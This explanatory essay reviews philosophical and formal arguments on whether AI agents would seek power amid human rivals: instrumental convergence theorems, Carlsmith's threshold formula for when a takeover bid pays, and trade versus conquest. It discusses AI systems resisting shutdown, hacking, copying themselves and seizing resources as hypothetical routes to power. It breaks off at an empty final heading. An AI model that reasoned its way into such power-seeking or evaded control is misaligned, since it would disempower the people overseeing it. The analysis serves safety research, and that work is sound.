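# Could an AI system gain political or economic power when others already compete for it?

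## What does it mean for an AI to seek power in a contested society?

Money, authority and influence help with almost anything a person might want to do, but few people ever gain much of them, largely because other people want them too. Anyone who seeks a fortune, a seat in parliament or a large following has to compete with firms, parties and broadcasters that already work full time at the same thing, and with current holders who defend what they have. Since 2008, a number of writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that because power is so useful, capable AI systems will tend to seek it, whatever their developers built them for, and may take it from people. This argument is about what an AI system would have reason to seek. How much power it could gain is a separate question, which depends on the people and organizations that already hold power or compete for it.

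### Agents and their goals

The prediction concerns AI agents, not every program that uses AI. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, defines an autonomous agent as software controlled by a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots. The agent keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps toward a user's goal, uses outside tools to carry them out, and acts without a person's approval at each step. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify. *ASTELD* also borrows a five-level scale of autonomy, which runs from systems that need an instruction for every action (level 1) to systems that run with no human oversight (level 5). OpenClaw, a current agent, reaches level 4 because it can split a complex goal into parts and carry out the whole.

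Philosophers tend to use a looser definition that doesn't mention language models. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an artificial agent as, very roughly, an AI system that has goals in the outside world and acts on its beliefs about that world to achieve them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps with something else, as a student passes exams to become a doctor.

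The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early form of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His standard example, in the published transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess, not to survive or gain wealth. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would give a very low score to any action that allows this, and would act to prevent it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

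Most later writers quote the instrumental convergence thesis as the philosopher Nick Bostrom worded it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, the preservation of the agent's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one helps people with many different goals stay out of trouble. Likewise, an AI agent could seek money or computing time without ambition in the human sense if it worked out that they would help with its task.

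Bostrom's most dramatic case, an AI system that gathers resources without limit and spreads through space, assumes that the system has no significant rivals. He allowed that when agents compete with others of similar power, trying to gain more resources may often not be worth the effort, and that an agent that starts late may find that others have already secured everything within reach. He did not claim to know how much these considerations weaken the thesis. An AI agent that starts work today is a late starter, since nearly everything it could use already belongs to somebody.

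### What counts as power

Power in this debate means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes it as whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective in a given environment. What counts as power therefore depends on the environment. For example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. Those objects gave the players power only within the game. In human societies, Carlsmith's examples include money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Tarsney would also include survival and information, since an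 agent must survive to have any power and has less of it without information.

The table lists six forms of power, who already competes for each, and some ways an AI agent might gain it.

| Form of power | Who already competes for it | A lawful route | An unlawful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and property | Firms, investors, households, thieves | Selling work or trading for an owner | Fraud, theft from accounts |
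| Legal authority | Officials, parties, company boards | An office delegates decisions to the system | Forged approvals, blackmail |
| Influence over people | Parties, advertisers, media, campaigners | Open advice and argument | Impersonation of real people for gain |
| Control of computers | Cloud companies, states, criminal hackers | Rented computing time, access that a user grants | Hacking, copying itself onto other people's machines |
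| Technology | Laboratories, firms, armed forces | Inventing something useful | Theft of designs |
| Force | Armies, police, armed groups | A military gives the system control of drones | Seizure of weapons |

An agent can often use one form of power to gain another, though rarely an equal amount. Money can buy computing time within minutes, but using it to gain political authority is slow, uncertain and legally restricted, so an agent that gains one form of power in the table may still fail to gain another.

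Much harmful behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. The system is misaligned, meaning its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend, and people in the second town may suffer badly. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. The distinction matters because the original fault can do damage only through the power the system already has.

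Some gains in power come at no one's expense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates power over other people from power to do things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power, but several people can gain power to do things at once. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Bales argues that the convergence thesis is fundamentally about power to do things. So an AI agent could in principle gain power by making something new, without having to outcompete anyone. However, many of the resources it would seek first are scarce, and acquiring them would leave less for others.

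### How much, by what route, and for whom

Claims about AI and power can refer to very different amounts of power. An AI might make a small gain, such as some extra money, a larger allowance of computing time, or a password. It might gain a large share of power in one domain, such as a dominant position in a market or a commanding bloc of votes. Or it might gain near-total control, which would require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the rest of the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows how widely such ambitions vary among people. Thorstad, like most workers, hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue great power in ways that seriously harm others, for example by robbing a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people do not find the prospect attractive.

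This subject became prominent because of fears of human disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's collective ability to shape their future. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative. An agent that obtains a little computing time without permission has shown that it can make a small gain, but whether it or its successors could make larger ones depends on the resistance they would meet.

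Thorstad's two examples, earning a salary and robbing a bank, differ in route as well as in amount. An agent on a lawful route sells, trades, invents or persuades openly, and competes with everyone else doing the same. An agent on an unlawful route steals, hacks, defrauds or coerces. It faces police, bank security and network defenders, as well as criminals who have been looking for the same weak points for years. Carlsmith's examples of unintended power-seeking are mostly unlawful, such as hacking, unauthorised copying, impersonation and illicit coordination with other AI systems. But he also includes making people more reliant on the system, which may be legal. An agent can also break the law without defying its user, as when it empties bank accounts on a fraudster's instructions.

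Bales compares an AI system's choice between force and peaceful exchange to a nation's choice between war and trade. If the system attacked people, they would probably retaliate with help from the AI systems they still controlled, so peaceful exchange might serve it better even if it cared nothing for human welfare.

It also matters whose power grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes AI power-seeking from misuse, in which a person uses AI to gain power. A rough test is who could redirect the resource if the person and the AI disagreed. If a trading program turns one million dollars into ten and its owner can close the account tomorrow, the owner has become richer and the program has gained little power. The program has gained power if it has moved the money to an account the owner cannot reach. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical review by the research group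 AI Impacts of the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival or long-term future, suggests that AI systems will probably receive no wages, so the proceeds of their work will go to their owners. It also acknowledges that an AI system could gain something for itself through its work. For example, a system that writes advertisements might include material that serves its own ends while still meeting the client's requirements.

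Many cases fall somewhere between the two accounts of the trading program and are hard to classify. An owner may keep the legal right to overrule a system but lose the practical ability to do so, because nobody on the staff still understands the business well enough to run it without the system.

### The seventh bakery

A shopping street shows what can happen when a newcomer enters a crowded market. If six bakeries take £12,000 a week between them, each takes £2,000 on average. A seventh opens that is just as good as the others and attracts some new customers. The bakeries' total takings rise to £12,600 a week, and each shop now takes £1,800. Of the newcomer's £1,800, £600 is new trade and £1,200 used to go to its neighbours. If rent, flour and wages cost the new shop £1,700 a week, its owner makes a profit of £100 a week.

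Trade on this street is contested, meaning that capable rivals already compete for it and defend their share. The six established bakeries are incumbents. An incumbent is any person, firm, state or AI system that already holds or competes for a source of power. The £100 is the marginal opportunity, which is what one more competitor could gain given what everyone else is already doing. It may not last, since the incumbents can cut their prices. The convergence thesis resembles the observation that customers on the street spend £12,600 a week on bread. That observation is true and explains why people open bakeries, but it doesn't show that the next one will make £100.

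Now suppose that crowds of commuters walk past at six in the morning, but all six bakeries open at eight. This is an overlooked opportunity, a possible gain that incumbents have not taken because they haven't seen it or because it would cost them too much. If the other bakers had not noticed the commuters, then within weeks they will copy a newcomer who opens at six. If they knew about the commuters but could not afford a night shift, a baker who already works nights to supply hotels can take the early trade and keep it until the others' costs fall. When the newcomer is an AI system, we therefore need to ask both what it would notice that others have missed and what it could do cheaply that others find expensive.

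One of two broad views is that competition leaves a new AI system little power to gain. AI Impacts points out that intelligence is only one asset among several, and that AI systems may lack money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness. Opponents also adapt. If prosecutors and defence lawyers were both superb AI systems, verdicts might come out much as before. Some tasks, such as designing a fork, also leave little room to improve on the best current performance.

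On the other view, a capable enough newcomer gains power despite the competition. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI systems might far exceed people at tasks that bring power, such as making money on the stock market or designing weapons. Because software is easy to copy, there could also be very many of these systems, and they could seize a great deal of power if they cooperated. People might also hand them power because they are useful. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* describes both a sudden route to power and a slow one, in which more capable systems gather resources a little faster than people do until they control most of what matters. The same page raises the objection that, in both cases, the people and organisations in the way will have advanced AI tools of their own, so the newcomer's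 advantage has to be measured against people who have those tools.

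## Does the usefulness of power predict that an AI will seek it?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would be useful to them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow do many things, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. To predict whether an agent will seek power, we also need to know what else it could do and how much it would value the results. Several writers have tried to make this prediction mathematically for an agent whose goals nobody knows.

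### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face. Given a strategy, only chance affects the outcome, so each strategy produces a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. L(X) is the set of all lotteries an agent in position X could get from its available strategies.

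Suppose a town will build a library, a swimming pool or a car park on an empty plot, and an AI agent may be able to influence the decision. Without influence, the agent faces one lottery, in which each project has a 1/3 chance. If it can veto the car park, it can also choose a lottery in which the library and the pool each have a 1/2 chance.

A utility function represents the agent's final goals by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Since we don't know what a future AI system will want, Tarsney generates the utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping the numbers between outcomes must leave the function as likely as before, no range of possible functions may have zero probability, and the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes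 to others. He calls an agent with such goals a random agent.

On this account, an agent has more power when it can reach a wider range of lotteries. Let Y be the position with no influence and X the position with an optional veto over the car park. The agent can get anything from X that it can get from Y, so L(Y) is a part of L(X). An agent that dislikes the car park does better from X. An agent that likes it can leave the veto unused, so it does equally well from either position, and we can assume it chooses by tossing a coin. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose X than Y. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the veto helps half the time and the coin toss selects X in half of the remaining cases, so the agent chooses X three times out of four.

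Suppose instead that X lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any project to any other. Every agent that prefers some projects to others would gain something, so a random agent is practically certain to choose X. Tarsney's first four propositions cover these two cases and two looser versions of them.

| Sense of power | When X gives more power than Y | What a random agent does |
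|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | L(X) contains all of L(Y) and more | Chooses X more often than Y, but not always |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | L(Y) lies inside L(X), away from its edges | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | L(X) contains L(Y) and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | L(Y), relabelled, lies inside L(X), away from its edges | Chooses X more often than Y, but not always |

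The relabelling allows for cases where two options give equal power but lead to different lotteries, such as a veto over the library and a veto over the car park.

Several items on Bostrom's list fit these definitions. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power expand the set in every direction if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this assumption is quite an idealization.

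Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two proofs are elementary but thinks we can still learn something from them about what an agent would give up. If X offers more power than Y in the sense of interiority, any agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach X. The more serious limitation is that neither inclusion nor interiority applies when an agent gains some possibilities by giving up others, as happens in most real choices.

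### Two positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney's fifth proposition shows that a better definition would not remove this difficulty. In position A, the agent can veto any one of the three projects, and a fair coin decides between the other two. In position B, it can campaign for any one project, which raises that project's chance to 3/5 and leaves each of the others with a 1/5 chance.

Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to both the library and the pool, and 0 to the car park. From A it can veto the car park and get an expected utility of 1. From B the best it can do is campaign for the library or the pool, which gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. Another agent assigns utility 1 to the pool and 0 to the other two. From A it can veto the library or the car park and get 1/2, whereas from B it can campaign for the pool and get 3/5.

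So the agent with one bad outcome, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", prefers A, and the agent with one good outcome, which he calls "hard to please", prefers B. His three conditions don't settle which kind a random agent is more likely to be, because they can hold when almost all agents are easy to please and also when almost all are hard to please. No complete ranking of positions by power can therefore always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. To predict a choice between A and B, we would have to know something about how the agent got its goals.

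Choices like this are common in politics and business. A minority shareholder with the right to block a merger has something like position A, and a lobbyist with a large budget has something like position B. The general claim that AI systems seek power is not enough to predict which position an AI system would prefer.

### Absolute power and a world of rivals

This problem disappears when an agent has absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that could decide alone what the town builds could choose any possible lottery, so no other position would be better for it, whether it was easy or hard to please. The expected utility of the agent that wants only the pool would rise from 3/5 to 1. The agent that hates the car park can already get 1 from position A, so it would neither gain nor lose.

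Complete control is arguably impossible, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Tarsney concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents of this kind unless they could already expect a very good result without it, or seeking it had very serious drawbacks.

He contrasts this with a world much like our own, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power closes off other attractive options, such as a quiet private life. In that world, knowing that power is a convergent goal may help us relatively little in predicting what AI agents will do.

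I think this is the most important result for a society where others already compete for power, because it means we can't establish that AI systems will seek power without also asking how much they could get.

The usefulness of power strongly predicts that an agent will seek it if the agent has no serious rivals, but only weakly if it has many. Competition therefore makes a bid for great power less likely to succeed and also gives less reason to expect an agent to make one. But the agent acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong.

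### Theorems about options and resources

Two earlier groups of authors reached conclusions that sound firmer. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move step by step through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each, a set-up known as a Markov decision process. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

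V\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to do well from s onwards, across many possible goals.

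Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be best. They define "most" by reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many reassignments favour each action. For example, if an agent must end up in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is being switched off, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The "off" state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one unchanging "game over" screen while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations.

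Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove it, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Their theorems cover only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. The paper also includes an environment in which gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

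In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that uses resources in a universe divided into separate regions. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. It can spend resources in any region, and extra resources never hurt it because it can leave them unused. The paper calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses up and yields something more, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than was used to make them.

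Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a certain region, but it can take more resources out of the region than it uses there, and the gain would let it do better elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. An agent that does care about the region will still do this if it gains enough elsewhere. For example, it will take the resources if they would add 8 units of utility elsewhere and nothing that happened in the region could lower its utility by more than 5. People live in one of these regions, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would not leave us alone merely because it was indifferent to us. It would trade with people for as long as it gained more from trade than from force. They think it is reasonable to assume that trade would gain it more only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

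The model barely addresses rivals. It assumes that the agent can predict what its actions will achieve in a region whether or not other agents live there, and the paper leaves competition between similarly powerful agents to future work. In a contested society, most resources have owners who defend them with locks, lawsuits or force, which can make them hard to acquire. The theorems show that an agent would take useful resources that were easy to acquire, but they assume that such resources exist.

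In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the result depends on how much the agent values the region where people live. Designers would presumably try to make it value that region highly, and the same theorems then imply that it would move resources there from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would find this only partly reassuring, because in their example the agent rearranges even the regions it values, and its idea of an improvement might not match ours.

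### Even odds

Gallow asks what we should expect of Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. The paper assumes that the value Sia places on each possible way the world could go has the same average, is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and tells us nothing about the value she places on any other. Under these assumptions, in any single decision, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. If she can either seize a power station or leave it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

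This seems to contradict Tarsney, but much of the disagreement comes from how they describe outcomes. Gallow counts the way something comes about as part of the outcome. Calculating the digits of π in peace and calculating them after seizing a power station are therefore different outcomes, and Sia might prefer either. Seizing the station never gives her everything she had before plus something extra, so one set of lotteries no longer contains the other. The agent in the town, by contrast, cared only about what the town built. Whether real AI systems will care how they get their results depends on their training, which we can't learn about from either proof. In a discussion of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that the way of spreading probabilities over desires was the place to object, and asked critics to propose a better one.

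Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. To illustrate the last, suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days and the game ends as soon as she takes one. If every ranking of the prizes is equally likely, the first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait.

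However, a preference for later choices isn't the same as a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, where each round survived brings another choice. The bias then favours roulette. The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people, because Sia may face more choices in a world with other decision-makers than in an empty one.

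*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even these modest findings, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. By contrast, *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of convergence that assumes nothing about which goals are likely. It treats the possibility that people will override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent, whatever it wants. But the paper concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

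### How much power, and at what cost to others?

Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims. Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for an existential threat depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, but Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support only a weaker claim.

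An agent may pass up power that would be useful to it because it also wants other things. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare as well as the things money would buy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

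Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland, so engineers could neutralize the threat by adding more harmless states. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same and would not be swayed by their number. But then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents will avoid being switched off relies on that number too.

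This objection seems to me hard to answer within the model.

 It doesn't show that AI systems will accept being switched off, only that counting reassigned rewards can't tell us whether they will.

Thorstad gives a further reason to distrust the count. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down a value function with those numbers swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with it. Likewise, training does not choose an AI system's values at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

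Thorstad reports a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence that training can instil sensible values. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that the model could recognize the problem, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

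A better reply to the sceptics is that a risk can be serious without being likely. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's own results allow for such a risk. In a decision with n options, Sia chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so if one of three options is a grab for power, she takes it at least a quarter of the time. That figure applies only if her desires are random, which Thorstad denies.

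An agent could also disempower people without wanting to, by taking resources for some other purpose. This gives some reason to expect that an agent that seeks power would do so catastrophically, but only if it could take a great deal with little effort or risk. An agent with the same goals but many capable rivals might settle for a small gain or none.

### When one agent's power is another's loss

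None of these definitions implies that an agent can gain power only by taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can bring about any possible order, so each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anybody else's. Gallow similarly sees no reason to assume that Sia's power and humanity's are zero-sum, meaning that one side could gain only what the other lost.

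The example works because the friends are willing to defer. If one of them refuses to eat olives and can veto them, the others can no longer choose any lottery that might result in olives. Tarsney suggests that when agents want different things and won't defer, power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. He leaves open exactly when an agent would benefit from disempowering others.

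The answer probably depends on the agent's goals as well as on its rivals. Suppose a residents' association in the town can block the swimming pool. An agent that wants only the pool has a reason to weaken the association, but an agent that only wants to avoid the car park can leave the association alone and support the library.

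## When is a bid for power worth its costs?

Power can help achieve a goal and still take far more effort and resources to gain than the goal is worth. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts review of the case for AI risk, uses her wish for good romance as an example. Controlling the universe would help her find it, other things being equal, but taking over the universe would require so much effort and so many resources that the plan isn't worth considering. Grace thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. An AI system would probably find a takeover easier than she would, partly because it could better survive the collapse of human civilization. But a takeover would have to be vastly easier for the AI system than for her before it became the best plan available.

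Carlsmith, like Gallow, thinks that few people should devote themselves to becoming billionaires by founding a company, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The money is equally useful either way, and the only difference is how hard it is to get.

### The terms of the choice

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't involve trying to. A later version applies the framework to an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system to steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to move to another country and live under a different identity.

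We can write this choice as a comparison between two quantities. The attempt is worth making if

p(W − C) + (1 − p)F > S

where the letters have these meanings:

- p is the chance of success, as the agent estimates it. The employee puts it at 1/2.
- W is the value to the agent of what it would have after winning, which Carlsmith calls ambition. For the employee, this is the value of $10 million to someone on the run.
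- C is the cost to the agent of what it must do in order to win, including breaking rules it cares about. Carlsmith calls this inhibition. The employee would have to lie and steal.
- F is the value of trying and failing. The lower it is, the stronger the agent's failure aversion. The employee might fail to get into the system without anyone noticing, or the police might catch her.
- S is the agent's satisfaction with its best cooperative option. The employee would keep her job and her salary.

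If winning is better than failing, rearranging the formula shows that a bid is worthwhile only if p is greater than (S − F)/(W − C − F). Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI system would calculate exact values like these, only that it would give outcomes more weight the more likely they are.

Suppose complete success is worth 1 to an AI agent, the steps towards it reduce that value by 0.1, and failure is worth 0 because the developers would shut the agent down. If the agent values cooperation at 0.6, a bid for power is better than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Now suppose that rivals would keep some of the power, so success is worth only 0.7 before subtracting the 0.1. Even certain success would then give the agent 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as cooperation, and any lower chance of success would make the bid worse than cooperation.

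An agent that gets almost nothing from cooperation is much harder to deter. If S is 0.05, the threshold is about 0.06 for the whole prize and 0.08 for the smaller one. The table also shows what happens if failure is much worse for the agent than getting nothing.

| The agent's situation | Chance of success needed for the whole prize (W = 1) | Chance needed if rivals keep a share (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
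| Good cooperative option (S = 0.6), failure worth nothing (F = 0) | 0.67 | No chance below 1 is enough |
| Good cooperative option (S = 0.6), bad failure (F = −0.5) | 0.79 | No chance below 1 is enough |
| Poor cooperative option (S = 0.05), failure worth nothing (F = 0) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Poor cooperative option (S = 0.05), bad failure (F = −0.5) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

In these examples, reducing the prize does the most to deter an agent that already does well by cooperating. It hardly affects an agent with little to lose, though the prospect of a bad failure raises that agent's threshold from 0.06 to 0.39. But Carlsmith urges great care about making failure worse for AI systems, for ethical and practical reasons.

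The value of the prize also depends on its condition when the winner gets it. Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI system that needed help from other AI systems with different goals would probably have to share what they won.

A bid for power may also take more time than an agent has. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not be able to break into extra computers and use them in time. Likewise, AI Impacts points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

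The calculation also assumes that the agent thinks of seizing power. Somebody going out for coffee doesn't usually consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, because the plan is so obviously bad. An AI system might overlook such a plan for the same reason. It might also overlook a plan that it would have chosen if it had thought of it, which Carlsmith compares to a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. Carlsmith finds this second possibility worrying to rely on, since people would be safe only as long as the system kept making the mistake.

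### Changing the options or the motives

Developers can influence this choice through what Carlsmith calls option control, which changes what an agent can do or what would happen if it did, and motivation control, which changes how much the agent values the results. Better computer security is option control because it lowers p. Training an agent to care more about honesty is motivation control, and it raises C for any plan that requires lying. Societies use both methods to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI have focused too much on the extremes, such as a system that people could trust with any amount of power, or restrictions that would hold however bad a system's motives were.

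Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk can skip most of the calculation because it assumes that an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the cost of failure hardly matters. If there are many routes to power, the system can probably find one that breaks none of the rules it cares about, so C is close to 0. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Tarsney similarly found that nearly absolute power would tempt most random agents.

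These simplifications stop working once a takeover becomes harder. Bostrom's example is a system that has to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has done so. Carlsmith points out that the plan would look less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the system down and destroy the paperclip. If the system was already 99.9% sure it had made a paperclip, a takeover attempt with that risk would lower its chance of ending up with one to at most 99%. If the only routes to power involved a few specific actions, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly crude training against those actions might also be enough to deter the system.

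Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible, but not at all obvious, that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligent agent an overwhelming advantage. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already be in use when this agent arrived, and some of them would be working on the security measures around it.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) contains an early version of this reasoning. It considers AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such systems would be less likely to succeed than very powerful ones, and they would have less reason to try. For example, if better security cut the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6 for the agent with a threshold of 0.67, the risk of a successful takeover would fall from 0.8 to zero, because the agent would no longer try. However, this works only if the agent judges its chances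 correctly. Among many agents with different estimates, the ones that overrate their chances are the most likely to try.

Shulman suggests building systems whose demands for resources people could meet while giving up little. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system would get by cooperating and what it would get from successful aggression.

### Trade, law and profit

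In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett argues, much as Bales does, that even a system that doesn't share human values might do better by trade than by conquest. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and use the proceeds to buy what it wanted, such as a vast number of paperclips. Barnett adds that other AI systems would fight a takeover that hindered their goals, and that somebody might discover the plan while the system was still looking for allies.

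In Barnett's view, a takeover can also be easy but irrational, because its advantage over compromise may shrink as it gets easier. A system capable of winning a war could probably also earn a great deal lawfully. Suppose it had a 99% chance of taking the whole prize, with the same cost of 0.1 and nothing if it failed. The attempt would be worth about 0.89, so a peaceful arrangement worth 0.9 would be better.

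Current law doesn't offer AI systems an arrangement like that. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law is likely to trap people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems some of the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts and own property. In the terms used here, this would raise S.

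Another argument for expecting restraint is that companies would want a system that weighs what a plan gains against the resources it uses. In many thought experiments, a system goes to extreme lengths for a tiny improvement. For example, a system that has to keep a button pressed might use up another star to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Companies have no commercial reason to build such a system, and the kind they would want would reject the plan as a very bad investment. But it would still have a reason to gain money or influence whenever it could do so at a profit, unless its designers had also made it count harm to other people against a plan.

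The case for trade is weakest for a badly misaligned system. If its goals have almost nothing in common with ours, it may place almost no value on anything we would be willing to offer. Its S would then be close to zero, as in the lower half of the table, and a modest chance of success might be enough to make a bid for power worthwhile. Barnett's argument can hold without shared values, but only if the system could buy much of what it wants.

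A peaceful outcome might also be bad for people. In the discussion of Carlsmith's framework, Erich Grunewald observed that early humans had similar reasons not to fight the Neanderthals. Violence brought losses for them too, no single human was in charge, and humans often fought one another, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of human activities. Barnett agreed that less intelligent populations sometimes disappear this way but denied that they generally do. Owen Cotton-Barratt noted that Barnett's argument offers little reassurance to anyone who also worries about non-violent takeovers. After gaining control peacefully, AI systems might use legitimate means to reduce people's rights and numbers until only a small population was left in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thinks a future in which AI systems lawfully gain almost all the wealth would be much better than a violent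 takeover, and not very bad in itself.

### Why small gains are different

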